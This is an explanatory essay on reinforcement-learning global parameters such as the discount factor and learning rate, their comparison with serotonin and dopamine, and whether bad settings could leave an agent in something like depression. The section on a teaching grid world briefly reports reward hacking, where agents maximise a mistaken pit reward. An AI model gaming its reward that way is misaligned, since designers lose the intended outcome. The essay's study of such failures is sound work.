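# Mood-Like Global Parameters in Reinforcement Learning and the Pathological Policies They Can Produce

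## How a reinforcement learner works, and why its settings are compared with brain chemicals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards the actions that scored well. This process depends on a few settings: how far ahead the agent looks, how fast it revises its estimates of reward, how strictly it acts on them, and how heavily it weighs losses against gains. Each setting is a global parameter, a single number that affects learning or choice in every situation the agent meets.

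Some neuroscientists think that serotonin, dopamine and a few other brain chemicals set similar parameters in animals, and that mood disorders may come from bad settings. If so, a single global parameter that is badly set or slowly drifts might likewise leave an artificial learner stuck in excessive pessimism or inaction, even while every other part of it works as designed. Whether that can happen depends on what the parameters do, which is easiest to see by following a very small agent through a few steps of learning.

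### A robot with a parcel

A courier robot in a small building starts at its dock. The corridor is one step away, and the office is one step beyond that. These places are the robot's states, and in each it has two actions, wait or move on. Entering the office with the parcel earns a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and everything else earns 0. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move on" or "wait at the dock nine times in ten".

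The corridor pays nothing, yet it is a good place to be, because a delivery usually follows. That is the difference between reward and value. As *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) puts it, reward marks what is good immediately and value what is good in the long run. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, give the standard formal version, in which the value of a state is the expected sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

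V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over whatever might happen under the current policy, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The robot does not know these values at the start. It keeps a value estimate for each state, begins with all of them at zero, and corrects them as it goes. One way to make the corrections is temporal-difference learning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts as one of the field's two foundational paradigms. (The other, the Monte Carlo method, waits for the end of an episode and uses the total.) After every step the agent computes a prediction error, δ (delta):

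δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The state it has just left is s, the state it has reached is s′, and r is the reward it received on the way. The first two terms are what the agent got plus what it now expects; the last is what it had expected before. It then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new evidence:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.1, and the robot always moves on. After about fifteen trips, its estimates are close to 4 for the dock and 8 for the corridor. It now moves from the dock into the corridor. The reward is 0, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and the dock's estimate rises from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 4.32. Although the robot received no reward on that step, it learned that the dock leads to a better place than it had estimated.

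The 8 came from learning on earlier trips. On the first trip, only the final step produces an error (δ = 10), and the corridor's estimate rises from 0 to 1. On the second, that 1 produces an error at the dock (δ = 0.9), and the dock's estimate rises to 0.09. The reward's effect on the estimates therefore spreads backwards from the office, one state at a time. If the building stays the same, the estimates settle at 10 for the corridor and 9 for the dock, where every prediction error is zero and learning stops. If the robot then finds the office locked and the trip ends, δ = 0 − 10 = −10, and the corridor's estimate drops to 9.

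The robot also uses these values to choose its actions. Moving on from the dock is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step and then moving on is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a robot that always chose the action with the higher value would never wait.

### Four numbers that apply everywhere

A reinforcement learner multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now if γ is 0.9, but about 0.01 if γ is 0.5. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting γ near 1 − 1/n if the goal is about n steps away.

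The learning rate, α, is the fraction of each prediction error that the agent adds to its estimate. In effect, it sets the length of the agent's memory. An agent with α = 0.1 averages over roughly its last ten outcomes, and one with α = 0.01 averages over roughly its last hundred.

The inverse temperature, β (beta), controls how strictly the agent picks the action with the highest value estimate. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value estimate). If the estimates are 9 for moving on and 8.1 for the other action, the robot moves on 71% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 10. At β = 0 it moves on half the time, because the estimates have no influence.

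The punishment weight, λ (lambda), is the factor by which the agent multiplies losses against gains. Say a swinging door sometimes knocks the robot in the corridor, and its designer scores a knock as a loss of 4. At λ = 1 the knock cancels less than half of a delivery; at λ = 3 it counts as 12 and outweighs the whole of one. (Many papers use the letter λ for something else, the eligibility trace, which controls how far back a prediction error reaches into the states just visited.)

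Learning changes the robot's value estimate for each place, or the millions of adjustable weights in a large neural network. The four parameters, which engineers call hyperparameters or metaparameters, control how learning and choice proceed. A person usually sets them by experience or by trying many combinations. Changing the corridor's estimate alters the robot's behaviour around the corridor, while changing α alters how it learns about everything.

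### Chemicals that reach most of the brain

Much of the signalling between nerve cells is point to point, with one cell releasing a fast transmitter, such as glutamate, onto the next. Hormones, at the other extreme, circulate slowly through the whole body. Neuromodulators fall in between, as the neuroscientist Zachary Mainen, of the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown in Lisbon, explained in a 2022 podcast interview with Nick Jikomes. The cells that release them sit in small clusters, many in the brainstem, and send fibres across much of the brain.

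Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, put the pools at thousands of cells in rodents and tens of thousands in humans. *Synthetic surprise as the foundation of the psychedelic experience* reports that serotonin cells make up less than 0.1% of neurons, yet their fibres reach virtually every brain area. So few cells could hardly carry separate instructions to each of their targets, but they could raise or lower one quantity in all of them together, as a change in α or γ does in a program. OIST's chapter draws this inference directly from the anatomy.

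Dopamine is the best case for the comparison. If a mouse unexpectedly gets a piece of cheese, its dopamine neurons fire. If a tone has come three seconds before the cheese often enough, they fire at the tone and hardly react to the cheese. If the tone sounds and no cheese follows, their firing briefly falls below its normal rate. (Mainen uses the mouse as an illustration; the classic experiments were on monkeys.) The robot's δ behaves much the same. It is 10 at the first delivery, zero once the corridor fully predicts the delivery, and −10 when the office is locked. Researchers had the equation from computer science before they recognised the pattern in recordings, which is a large part of why the match impressed them. The match is not perfect, however. Avery and Krichmar list evidence that dopamine neurons also respond to striking or novel events regardless of reward, and that animals with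 depleted dopamine can still learn, though they perform worse.

δ is a signal rather than a parameter because it changes from one moment to the next, while α and γ stay fixed unless something adjusts them. The dopamine result shows that a widely released chemical can behave like a quantity in the algorithm, but it does not show whether another such chemical sets a parameter.

The common antidepressants called SSRIs block the reabsorption of serotonin and so raise its concentration between cells. Because these drugs help some patients, people concluded that serotonin must be involved in mood. Mainen told Jikomes that this was a "reverse inference", an argument from a drug's effect back to the chemical's normal role, and that nobody had first discovered a mood signal in serotonin neurons.

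### Doya's proposal

The Japanese computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya observed in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999) that most learning robots could work only in laboratories, because a human expert had to retune their hyperparameters for each task. Even primitive animals learn without such help, so he reasoned that the brain must have some way of adjusting its own learning settings, which he called metalearning. The widely projecting neuromodulators were the obvious candidates for this role.

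He proposed one role for each of four chemicals, and described the full scheme in a 2002 paper. In this scheme, dopamine carries the prediction error δ, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature β, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. The scheme doesn't include the punishment weight, although a rival theory of the same period connected serotonin with the prediction of punishment.

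The reasons behind the assignments differ in strength. Acetylcholine affects how readily connections between neurons change, which is close to what a learning rate does. Noradrenaline seems to help animals switch between concentrating on a task and scanning for alternatives, and β controls much the same trade-off. The proposal for serotonin came before the experiments on delayed reward that Lee and colleagues cite in its favour, which all date from 2007 or later.

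In the same 1999 text, Doya made the claim most relevant to mood, that many affective and mental disorders result from the "runaway" of learning systems. A system that tunes its own settings can tune them badly, and on this view some illnesses are the visible effects of bad tuning. Doya gave the idea one sentence and no worked example, and he didn't specify which parameter runs away or what keeps it from returning to normal.

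Lee and colleagues call the four-part mapping one of the earliest and arguably the most influential of its kind, but also "potentially overly simplistic". They wanted an artificial agent that adjusts its parameters as an animal might, so they needed to know which parameter each chemical changes and what events raise or lower the chemical's level. For acetylcholine and noradrenaline, they found usable theories of both the parameter and the events, based on different kinds of uncertainty, and their agent adjusts α and β accordingly. They left serotonin out because, in their judgement, nobody had a satisfactory account of what controls its level, and the evidence did not support a single interpretation.

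Avery and Krichmar mention later models that instead link the learning rate to serotonin, and others that link it to noradrenaline. Doya has changed his view too. In *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of both can learn gradually, explore more and wait for distant rewards, so on this account a rise in serotonin would change three parameters at once, lowering α and β and raising γ. Doya and his colleagues say that many observations do not fit even this version.

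### Mainen's argument

Doya had used the theory of machine learning to think about brains, whereas Mainen used the brain to think about machines in a 2018 talk at a New York University symposium on computation in brains and machines. The programme lists the talk as "Serotonin and the regulation of neural inference and learning" (NYU, 2018). Mainen also made the argument afterwards in an interview with the magazine *Science*.

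Mainen began from computational psychiatry, which models mental illness with algorithms such as reinforcement learning. The field assumes that studying a fault in the algorithm can help explain something about a patient. The Next Web's *Let’s not accidentally build depressed robots* (2019) repeats his remark that "if you reverse the arrow", there is no clear reason why an AI should be exempt from what goes wrong in patients.

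Mainen thinks serotonin neurons signal surprise rather than happiness, and that this signal helps to break down outdated beliefs. Vice's *If AI Thinks Like a Human It May Get Depressed* quotes him describing their message as "not good or bad, but more 'oops' or surprise". He had evidence from mice. *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, reported that these neurons respond to outcomes both better and worse than expected. On this reading, depression is partly a failure to adapt. His example was a person who suffers a severe injury and cannot adjust to life with the disability.

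The Next Web's *Future AI may hallucinate and get depressed* (2018) argues that if serotonin helps to solve a general problem that any intelligent system faces, engineers might build something with a similar function. If serotonin can go wrong in humans, its equivalent could then go wrong in a machine. The whole argument depends on the first condition, because serotonin may instead be "just a biological quirk", in which case nothing follows for machines.

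As stated, the argument is hard to deny but does not establish much, because any component can go wrong. A machine that failed in the *same way*, by settling into a bad pattern and staying there, would be interesting, but its equivalent of serotonin would have to share serotonin's weaknesses as well as its purpose. An engineer who solved the problem of outdated beliefs by other means might get other faults. Mainen is careful about the first premise. He told Jikomes that his view of serotonin was by no means a consensus in the field, and that he was not sure it was one in his own laboratory.

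In that later conversation he also raised a stronger possibility, asking whether depression is unavoidable in a system made as adaptive as possible, rather than an accident of biology. Even the best available compromise between flexibility and stability might sometimes fail this way. He added that no one could yet say much about it.

Doya and Mainen also match serotonin to different settings. Doya originally matched it to the discount factor. Mainen's account puts it closer to the learning rate, α, but involves more than a single fraction. He asks what a mouse should do when it finds no seeds under a tree that has always had them. The mouse could overwrite what it learned about the tree, and a higher α would make it do so faster. Or it could keep the old estimate, start a second one for the new season, and go back to the first when the seeds return. The courier robot has only one estimate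 per place, so it can only overwrite, whatever its α.

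## What makes a parameter mood-like and a policy pathological

Neither Doya nor Mainen specified what a machine would need in order to have something like a mood. A badly chosen learning rate may spoil everything the agent learns, but it is hardly mood-like, because it stays fixed while moods change with events. They also did not say how to recognise a pathological policy. A courier robot that sits at its dock all day may have a faulty setting, or it may have correctly learned that the office is locked.

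### Four tests for a mood-like modulator

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood speeds up learning when many rewards change together. If heavy rain makes fruit more plentiful on every tree in a forest, an animal that uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with a separate estimate for each tree, must discover the improvement tree by tree. In this account, an animal with moods also carries a running record of its recent prediction errors from one tree to the next. When the record is high, each new fruit seems better than it is, so the estimates rise faster.

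Their account suggests that a global parameter is a mood-like modulator if it acts across tasks, changes slowly, responds to outcomes, and alters how the agent later learns or chooses. "Slowly" means over many outcomes, but not necessarily over weeks, since the moods that psychologists induce in the laboratory usually last less than two hours.

An earlier model by Eldar and Niv, which *Navigating Uncertainty* sets out, shows how little machinery this takes. After each outcome, mood (m) moves a small fraction η (eta) of the way towards the latest prediction error:

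m ← m + η(δ − m)

The agent then learns from a perceived reward, r × bᵐ, in place of the real one. If the constant b is above 1, a good mood enlarges rewards and a bad mood shrinks them. (The full model also squeezes m to keep it between −1 and 1.)

Suppose the courier robot works this way, with η = 0.1, α = 0.1 and b = 2, and a delivery earns a reward of 1 rather than 10. The robot fully expects to deliver its parcel but finds the office locked five times in a row. Its mood falls from 0 to about −0.3. If it then delivers to a different room, it learns from that delivery as if the reward were only about 0.8.

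Some evidence suggests that people work like this. In a gambling task that Eldar and colleagues describe, players' happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much they had won. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. In another experiment, volunteers learned about one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a second set that paid about as well. When they later chose between the two sets, those who had won on the wheel preferred the second set and those who had lost preferred the first. The wheel was unrelated to the machines, so it presumably affected something more general than the estimate for any one machine. However, the effect appeared in people who described their own emotions as unstable, so it may not apply to everyone.

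The influence of mood on later learning is also hard to measure. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial mood ratings from models with known parameter values, then tried to recover those values from the ratings. They recovered the weight of past outcomes fairly well. For the parameter that controls how mood affects the perception of new outcomes, the true and recovered values correlated at less than 0.4 once the ratings contained realistic noise.

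### How the ordinary parameters do on the tests

The discount factor, learning rate, inverse temperature and punishment weight all pass the first and last tests, but as engineers normally use them, they fail the other two because they are constants. Engineers often lower the learning rate during training, but usually on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing.

To pass all four tests, a parameter must be linked to how well things have recently gone for the agent, and researchers have built such links. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on artificial agents with simulated emotions. Some of these agents compare their average reward over a short period with the average over a long one, and use the result as a measure of how well things are going. Others use emotion signals to adjust the parameters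 in Doya's scheme. In a 2012 system by Shi and colleagues, for example, anger changes β, fear changes α and relief changes γ.

Suppose the courier robot compares its last ten trips with its last thousand and lowers β when the recent average is worse. A week of locked doors would then make it act more randomly throughout the building, even on routes that still work.

| Quantity | Acts across tasks | Changes slowly | Responds to outcomes | Alters later learning or choice |
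|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ, α, β or λ | Yes | No, it is constant | No | Yes |
| α that falls on a timetable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prediction error δ | No, it corrects the latest estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| β that follows average reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Mood and emotion

The prediction error fails two of the tests, but some theorists think emotions are prediction errors. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, defines emotions as reactions to events, including imagined ones. On this theory, joy is a positive prediction error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that the agent anticipates by simulating what might happen next. In Broekens's example, his six-year-old son looks into a ravine while his wife holds on to the boy. The boy feels no fear because he doesn't imagine falling. His mother does, and the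 simulated loss produces a negative error, which is her fear.

When the robot finds the office locked and δ is −10, it would therefore be in a state that corresponds to distress. Broekens claims only that such a machine simulates the emotion, not that it feels anything. He explicitly excludes mood and depression from the theory because they last longer and don't belong to a single event. Carrillo and colleagues make a similar distinction, with emotion closely tied to one event and mood reflecting the cumulative effect of many.

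If we put these theories together, δ is the emotion and m is the mood, which is roughly a moving average of emotions. The next outcome replaces an emotion in this sense, so the emotion can produce a lasting failure only by changing a value estimate or the mood.

### Four reasons why a robot might stay at its dock

Suppose the courier robot waits at its dock day after day. The designer may have set the reward for saving electricity so high that waiting scores best. Or delivering may score best, but the robot has never learned this. Or the office may usually be locked, so waiting is sensible given what the robot has seen. Or a setting such as λ may be so high that one bump from the swinging door outweighs any number of deliveries. The robot's behavior looks the same in all four cases, but they need different repairs, and only in the last is a global parameter clearly the cause.

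*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* sorts human failures in a similar way, tracing them to how a person frames the task, the mental mechanisms that solve it, or the data the environment has supplied. Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, apply the same division to machines, whose failures can come from the wrong problem, the wrong solution or the wrong environment.

A bad global parameter can fit in more than one place in this scheme. The discount factor and the punishment weight help define the problem, because they determine which policy is best. The learning rate and the inverse temperature are part of the method for solving it. Any of these parameters could also have a value left over from an environment that has since changed.

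### A pit worth five points

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a program for teaching reinforcement learning to undergraduates. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of +10 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 with each step, and falling into either of two pits ends the episode with a loss of 10. The agent uses Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of every action in every square. It moves at random 30% of the time to explore, and its discount factor γ is 0.95.

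Students can edit the rewards, and many will want to see what happens if the reward for a pit is +5. Jueng trained ten agents with that reward for 600 trips each. All ten learned to walk into a pit, and every training trip ended in one.

It would be natural to conclude that the pit had become the best place to go, but it hadn't. In such a small world, a standard method called value iteration can compute the best policy exactly. The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. After discounting and step costs, the two routes are worth:

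pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.29 ≈ 4.0

goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.60 ≈ 6.38

The pit is the better choice only if it pays more than about 7.77. At +5, all ten agents still learned to take it, because it was nearer and ended the trip, so they rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. When Jueng raised the reward to +20, the pit route was worth 16.86, and all ten agents again learned to take it, which was now the better choice. They were maximising a reward that was itself a mistake, which researchers call reward hacking. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking too.

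The discount factor complicates this distinction. With γ at 0.8, the same calculation gives about 2.3 for the +5 pit and about 1.7 for the goal, so the pit is now optimal under the agent's own objective. Changing this one global parameter means that an agent that walks into the pit has reached its optimum, whereas before it was stuck short of it.

Whether a policy is pathological must therefore depend on what the designer wanted, because a bad γ or λ changes the agent's own objective along with its behaviour. Jueng keeps the designer's objective separate from the agent's by comparing settings on total undiscounted reward. On that measure, the best route in the original grid earns 9.3 whatever γ the agent uses.

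### Resting when times are good

An agent can also do badly for a while when nothing is wrong with its objective, its learning or its settings. In *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015) studied why low mood in people often persists after their situation has improved. They calculated the optimal behaviour for an animal in a changeable world, then checked how often an animal behaving this way would look depressed.

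At each step, the animal in the model either tries or rests. Resting gives no reward, while trying gives +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The chance of success is 80% in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. Conditions switch between good and bad either quickly (a 40% chance at each step) or slowly (1%), and very occasionally the switching speed changes. The animal knows all these numbers but can't see which conditions it is in. It can only infer this from whether its tries succeed or fail, so it is sometimes worth trying even when failure is more likely, to gain information.

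Trimmer and colleagues computed the policy with the highest long-run rate of reward and simulated many individuals following it. After 1,000 steps, the shares of individuals still trying were as follows.

| | Conditions switch quickly | Conditions switch slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 68% | 91% |
| Bad conditions | 61% | 18% |

Even in good conditions that were unlikely to change soon, almost one in ten individuals was resting when it should have been trying, although all of them were following the best available policy. Most of those resting had not yet found out that conditions had improved. If the good conditions lasted, the share trying rose towards 100%.

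Whether these individuals are "depressed" depends on the definition, and Trimmer and colleagues considered five. The first is resting when trying would be better, but conditions may have improved only a moment ago. The second is how long an individual rests, but resting is correct in bad conditions. The third counts only rest in good conditions, which still includes individuals that couldn't have known conditions had improved. The fourth is fairer because it requires that the individual has tried at least once since the improvement, but that attempt may have failed through bad luck. The fifth and strictest requires that the individual has tried *and succeeded* since conditions became good, and still rests.

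A small fraction of individuals met even this definition. Some succeeded and then had a run of bad luck. Others appeared in a version of the model where individuals were sometimes forced to try. One who was already convinced that conditions were bad might then succeed and still be convinced.

After 20 successes in a row, a few failures were enough to cause a long rest, whereas after only five successes it took more failures. A long good spell is evidence that conditions seldom change, so when they turn bad, the animal expects them to stay bad. This assumes that good and bad conditions are equally persistent. Without that assumption, as Trimmer and colleagues point out, a good start might instead teach the animal that conditions are generally good.

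In *George C Williams Prize 2015*, the committee that awarded the paper the prize (Read, Bentley and Haig, 2016) summarised the paper's view of depression as a harmful but unavoidable side effect of good learning rules. They added that they had no idea how many cases this might explain. The model includes only trying and resting, not feelings, and Trimmer and colleagues say it may be closer to learned helplessness, in which repeated failure teaches an animal to stop trying.

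For an artificial agent, the model means that a spell of inaction is weak evidence of a fault. Someone who knew that conditions were good would see the resting individual making a mistake, but no other policy would do better on average with the same information. Nor does the mistake last indefinitely. The animal knows that conditions change, so its confidence that they are good creeps back up while it rests, and eventually it tries again. Even after a long series of failures, the wait levels off at 13 steps. (It rises to 44 if the animal expects to be forced to try half the time and the forcing never comes.)

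### When the number itself is at fault

One can test whether a parameter is to blame by changing only that parameter and retraining the agent. Jueng did this with the original rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 or 0.95, the agents learned the best route and earned 9.3. With γ at 0, they never solved the task, and their score after 600 trips was −6.1. Only the discount factor differed, so it caused the failure. The program was much less sensitive to its other settings. Learning rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 all eventually led to the best route, although a small grid is an easy test.

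The same check would reveal a real defect in Trimmer's animal. Suppose conditions switch quickly but the animal is built to assume that they always switch slowly. It would rest far too long after each run of failures, and correcting its assumption would fix the problem. Its resting would look like a healthy animal's, except that it would rest more than the evidence justified.

### The argument in four premises

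With these definitions, the claim that a bad global parameter could leave an artificial agent in something like a depression comes down to four premises:

1. One number reaches the whole agent.
2. Some values of that number produce pessimism or inaction.
3. The result is stable, so that further experience at the same setting does not dislodge it.
4. Nothing in the agent or its training corrects the number.

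The argument doesn't strictly need a mood-like modulator, because a constant set badly at the start could satisfy all four premises. A modulator adds a way for the parameter to reach a bad value without anyone choosing it, and Eldar and colleagues think that a bad mood can reinforce itself.

In a program like Jueng's, one number affects the whole agent by construction. It is much less certain that serotonin does this in a brain, or that a single parameter does in a large AI system with many parts. Whether a parameter has a value that produces pessimism or inaction is partly a matter of arithmetic, and may differ for each parameter. Jueng's agents with γ at 0 failed, but they aren't an example of inaction, because the grid offers no way to rest. Schulz and Dayan describe a closer case from engineering, where some controllers act less when they are more uncertain. Great uncertainty can switch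 them off altogether, which also prevents them from learning.

The stability requirement excludes Trimmer's animals, which rest at the wrong times but start trying again without any change to their settings. Jueng's agents with γ at 0 are stable, at least over 600 trips, but they fail the last premise because a student can cure them by moving a slider and training them again.

Schulz and Dayan point out that an engineer can reset a global parameter that is wrong, whereas a bad habit spread over the millions of weights in a neural network can't realistically be corrected by editing the weights one at a time. A global parameter is dangerous because it affects so much of the agent's behaviour, but this also makes it easy to repair, provided that someone notices the problem. Schulz and Dayan suggest that resetting it might also clear away the bad behaviour the agent has already learned. That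 is less certain when the agent gathers its own experience, since a robot that has learned to stay at its dock will not find out that the office is open.

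## The discount factor: short horizons, instability and the serotonin theory of patience

Of the four parameters, the discount factor γ can cause inaction most simply. If an action brings an early penalty and a late reward, a low enough γ can make staying put the best choice by the agent's own objective, even when the agent knows exactly what the action will bring.

### How far ahead an agent looks

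Because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, the weights of successive rewards are 1, γ, γ² and so on. Their sum, H, measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent takes into account:

H = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γH = H − 1, and therefore:

H = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so small changes in γ near 1 greatly change the horizon. An agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of breaking down after each step would also last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) mentions that some planning programs search that many steps ahead.

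For most agents, however, rewards beyond the horizon still matter. A reward exactly one horizon away counts for about a third of its full value, so a large reward can be worth pursuing from much further away.

### A delivery that is not worth making

Suppose the courier robot can set out for a distant building, taking a penalty of 1 now and receiving a reward of 10 after 20 steps. Staying at the dock earns a reward of 0. Setting out is worth 10γ²⁰ − 1, which is positive only if γ is greater than 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89.

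| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Present value of the reward | Value of setting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.22 | +0.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.58 | +2.58 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.18 | +7.18 |

At γ = 0.85 the robot stays at the dock for good. By the designer's undiscounted measure, it gives up 9 each time.

The robot correctly predicts a reward of 10 at the far end. The present value is only 0.39 because the robot's objective gives late rewards so little weight, not because the robot is pessimistic about the reward.

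One could tell this robot from a pessimistic one by forcing both to make the trip. A robot that had underestimated the reward would get a positive prediction error on arrival and raise its estimates, and after enough trips it would set out unprompted. The short-sighted robot finds what it expected at every step. All its prediction errors are zero, so it learns nothing new, and next time it stays at the dock again. More experience at the same γ cannot dislodge this policy. (Whether restoring γ would be enough is a separate question, because a robot that never set out may have no experience of the reward.)

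A low γ leads to inaction only where doing nothing gives the best immediate reward. An agent with a low γ will take a small reward nearby, as Jueng's agents would take the five-point pit at γ = 0.8. The same γ can therefore produce behaviour that looks like apathy in one environment and impulsiveness in another. Raising γ also doesn't always push behaviour in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple fork where the left branch is best at very low and very high values of γ, but the right branch is best in between.

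### Short horizons in artificial agents

The documented case most like the robot's comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025). An agent controlled an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for a solution by generating batches of candidates and keeping the best. At each step the agent chose the batch size. Its reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of candidates tested, so a small batch always subtracted less from the reward at that step, but a larger one could shorten the search.

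With γ at 0.99, deep Q-learning agents tended to get stuck choosing the smallest batch size in every state. On the smallest problems, a good search took about 67 steps, which is within the 100-step horizon, and the best policy from training matched a standard one derived from theory. On problems twice as large, a good search took about 150 steps, and the agent's best policy was about 8% slower than the standard one. On the largest problems in this test, it was 37% slower. Raising γ to 0.9998, with everything else unchanged, made the agent's best policy on those largest problems 3% faster than the standard one.

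Subtracting a suitable constant from every reward also freed the agent, with γ still at 0.99. This makes actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores more. Poor exploration was therefore at least part of the problem. Combining the subtraction with the change in γ made training much less stable than either change alone. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly rather than choosing actions by their estimated values, showed no clear gain from a higher γ.

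It is also easy to blame a short horizon wrongly. In *Planning or Learning* (2026), an agent scheduled maintenance for several machines and let six failures happen, whether each failure cost 100 or 5,000. Subtracting the cost of the failures from the totals leaves exactly 7,534 in every case, so the agent apparently behaved the same way even when failures were fifty times more expensive. The paper suggests a mismatch between the discount factor and the length of the task, and calls this a plausible heuristic explanation rather than a proof. But raising γ alone from 0.99 to 0.999 changed little, which gives the explanation little support.

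Gathering information often means less reward now and more later, so a short horizon can also stop an agent from looking for it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares agents that value information in itself with agents that plan only for reward. At γ = 0.99, the information-seekers' success rate was higher by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and by 22 in a task of choosing among uncertain options. At γ = 0.9, the two kinds of agent behaved identically. Most of the change in this gap came between γ = 0.95 and 0.99. In a third task, γ made almost no difference.

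Language models trained as agents show a similar pattern. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents averaged 12.4 steps in a set of text-based household tasks at γ = 0.5 and 43.9 steps at γ = 1. Low values of γ shrank the reward for exploring, so training mostly taught the agents to go straight for the goal. Very high values led them to collect redundant information that interfered with their decisions.

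### Why not set γ close to 1?

Setting γ at 0.9999 could remedy the problems that short horizons cause, but long-range values are harder to learn.

Temporal-difference learning calculates each state's value from the estimated value of the next state, so an error in one estimate passes back to the state before it, reduced only by the factor γ. If the agent updates every state once per round, shrinking an error to a tenth of its initial size can take 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, 229 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. A neural network also adds small new errors in each round, and these can accumulate to as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the error from a single round.

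*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reports that most algorithms for learning discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. Engineers also cannot easily calculate how high γ needs to be, because that depends on how the environment works, which the agent has yet to learn.

Even small changes in γ can affect performance. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on a set of simulated mazes. The middle value gave the best average result, and performance dropped at larger γ. Discounting may not explain the whole drop, because the experimenters had tied a second parameter to γ, so it changed too.

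Some of the instability at high γ comes from common learning methods rather than from long horizons themselves, and can be avoided. If an agent earns 5 per step on average, then at γ = 0.999 every value estimate includes the same 5,000, while the differences that determine its choices may be only 1 or 2. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward before learning. This improved performance substantially at commonly used discount factors, and by more as γ approached 1. Adding a constant to every reward badly hurt the ordinary methods but did not affect the centred ones. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring also removed the harm from a large constant in deep reinforcement learning.

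### When a shorter horizon helps

Long horizons also magnify mistakes in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. A planner had to infer how each world worked from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour in it. They then scored the planner's plans in the original world with a discount factor of 0.99.

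The planner often did better if it used a lower γ than the one in its score. Its loss followed a U-shape. With γ too low, it ignored rewards that mattered, and with γ too high, it built elaborate plans on accidents in the data. More data moved the best γ upwards. Their formula for the greatest likely loss shows both effects:

loss ≤ R(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(C/n)

Here γ* is the discount factor in the score, R is the largest reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and C grows slowly with the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term disappears when γ reaches γ*. The second grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99, and only more data can shrink it. (The formula gives an upper limit, so actual losses may be far smaller.)

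In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that temporal-difference learning with a reduced γ makes the same updates as learning with the full γ plus a penalty on the square of each value estimate, once one rescales the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty pulls all estimates towards zero, shrinking expected losses as well as gains, so a low γ does not make an agent generally pessimistic. In their experiments, lowering γ helped most when the data were scarce, evenly spread over the states, and gathered by a process that moved slowly between parts of the environment.

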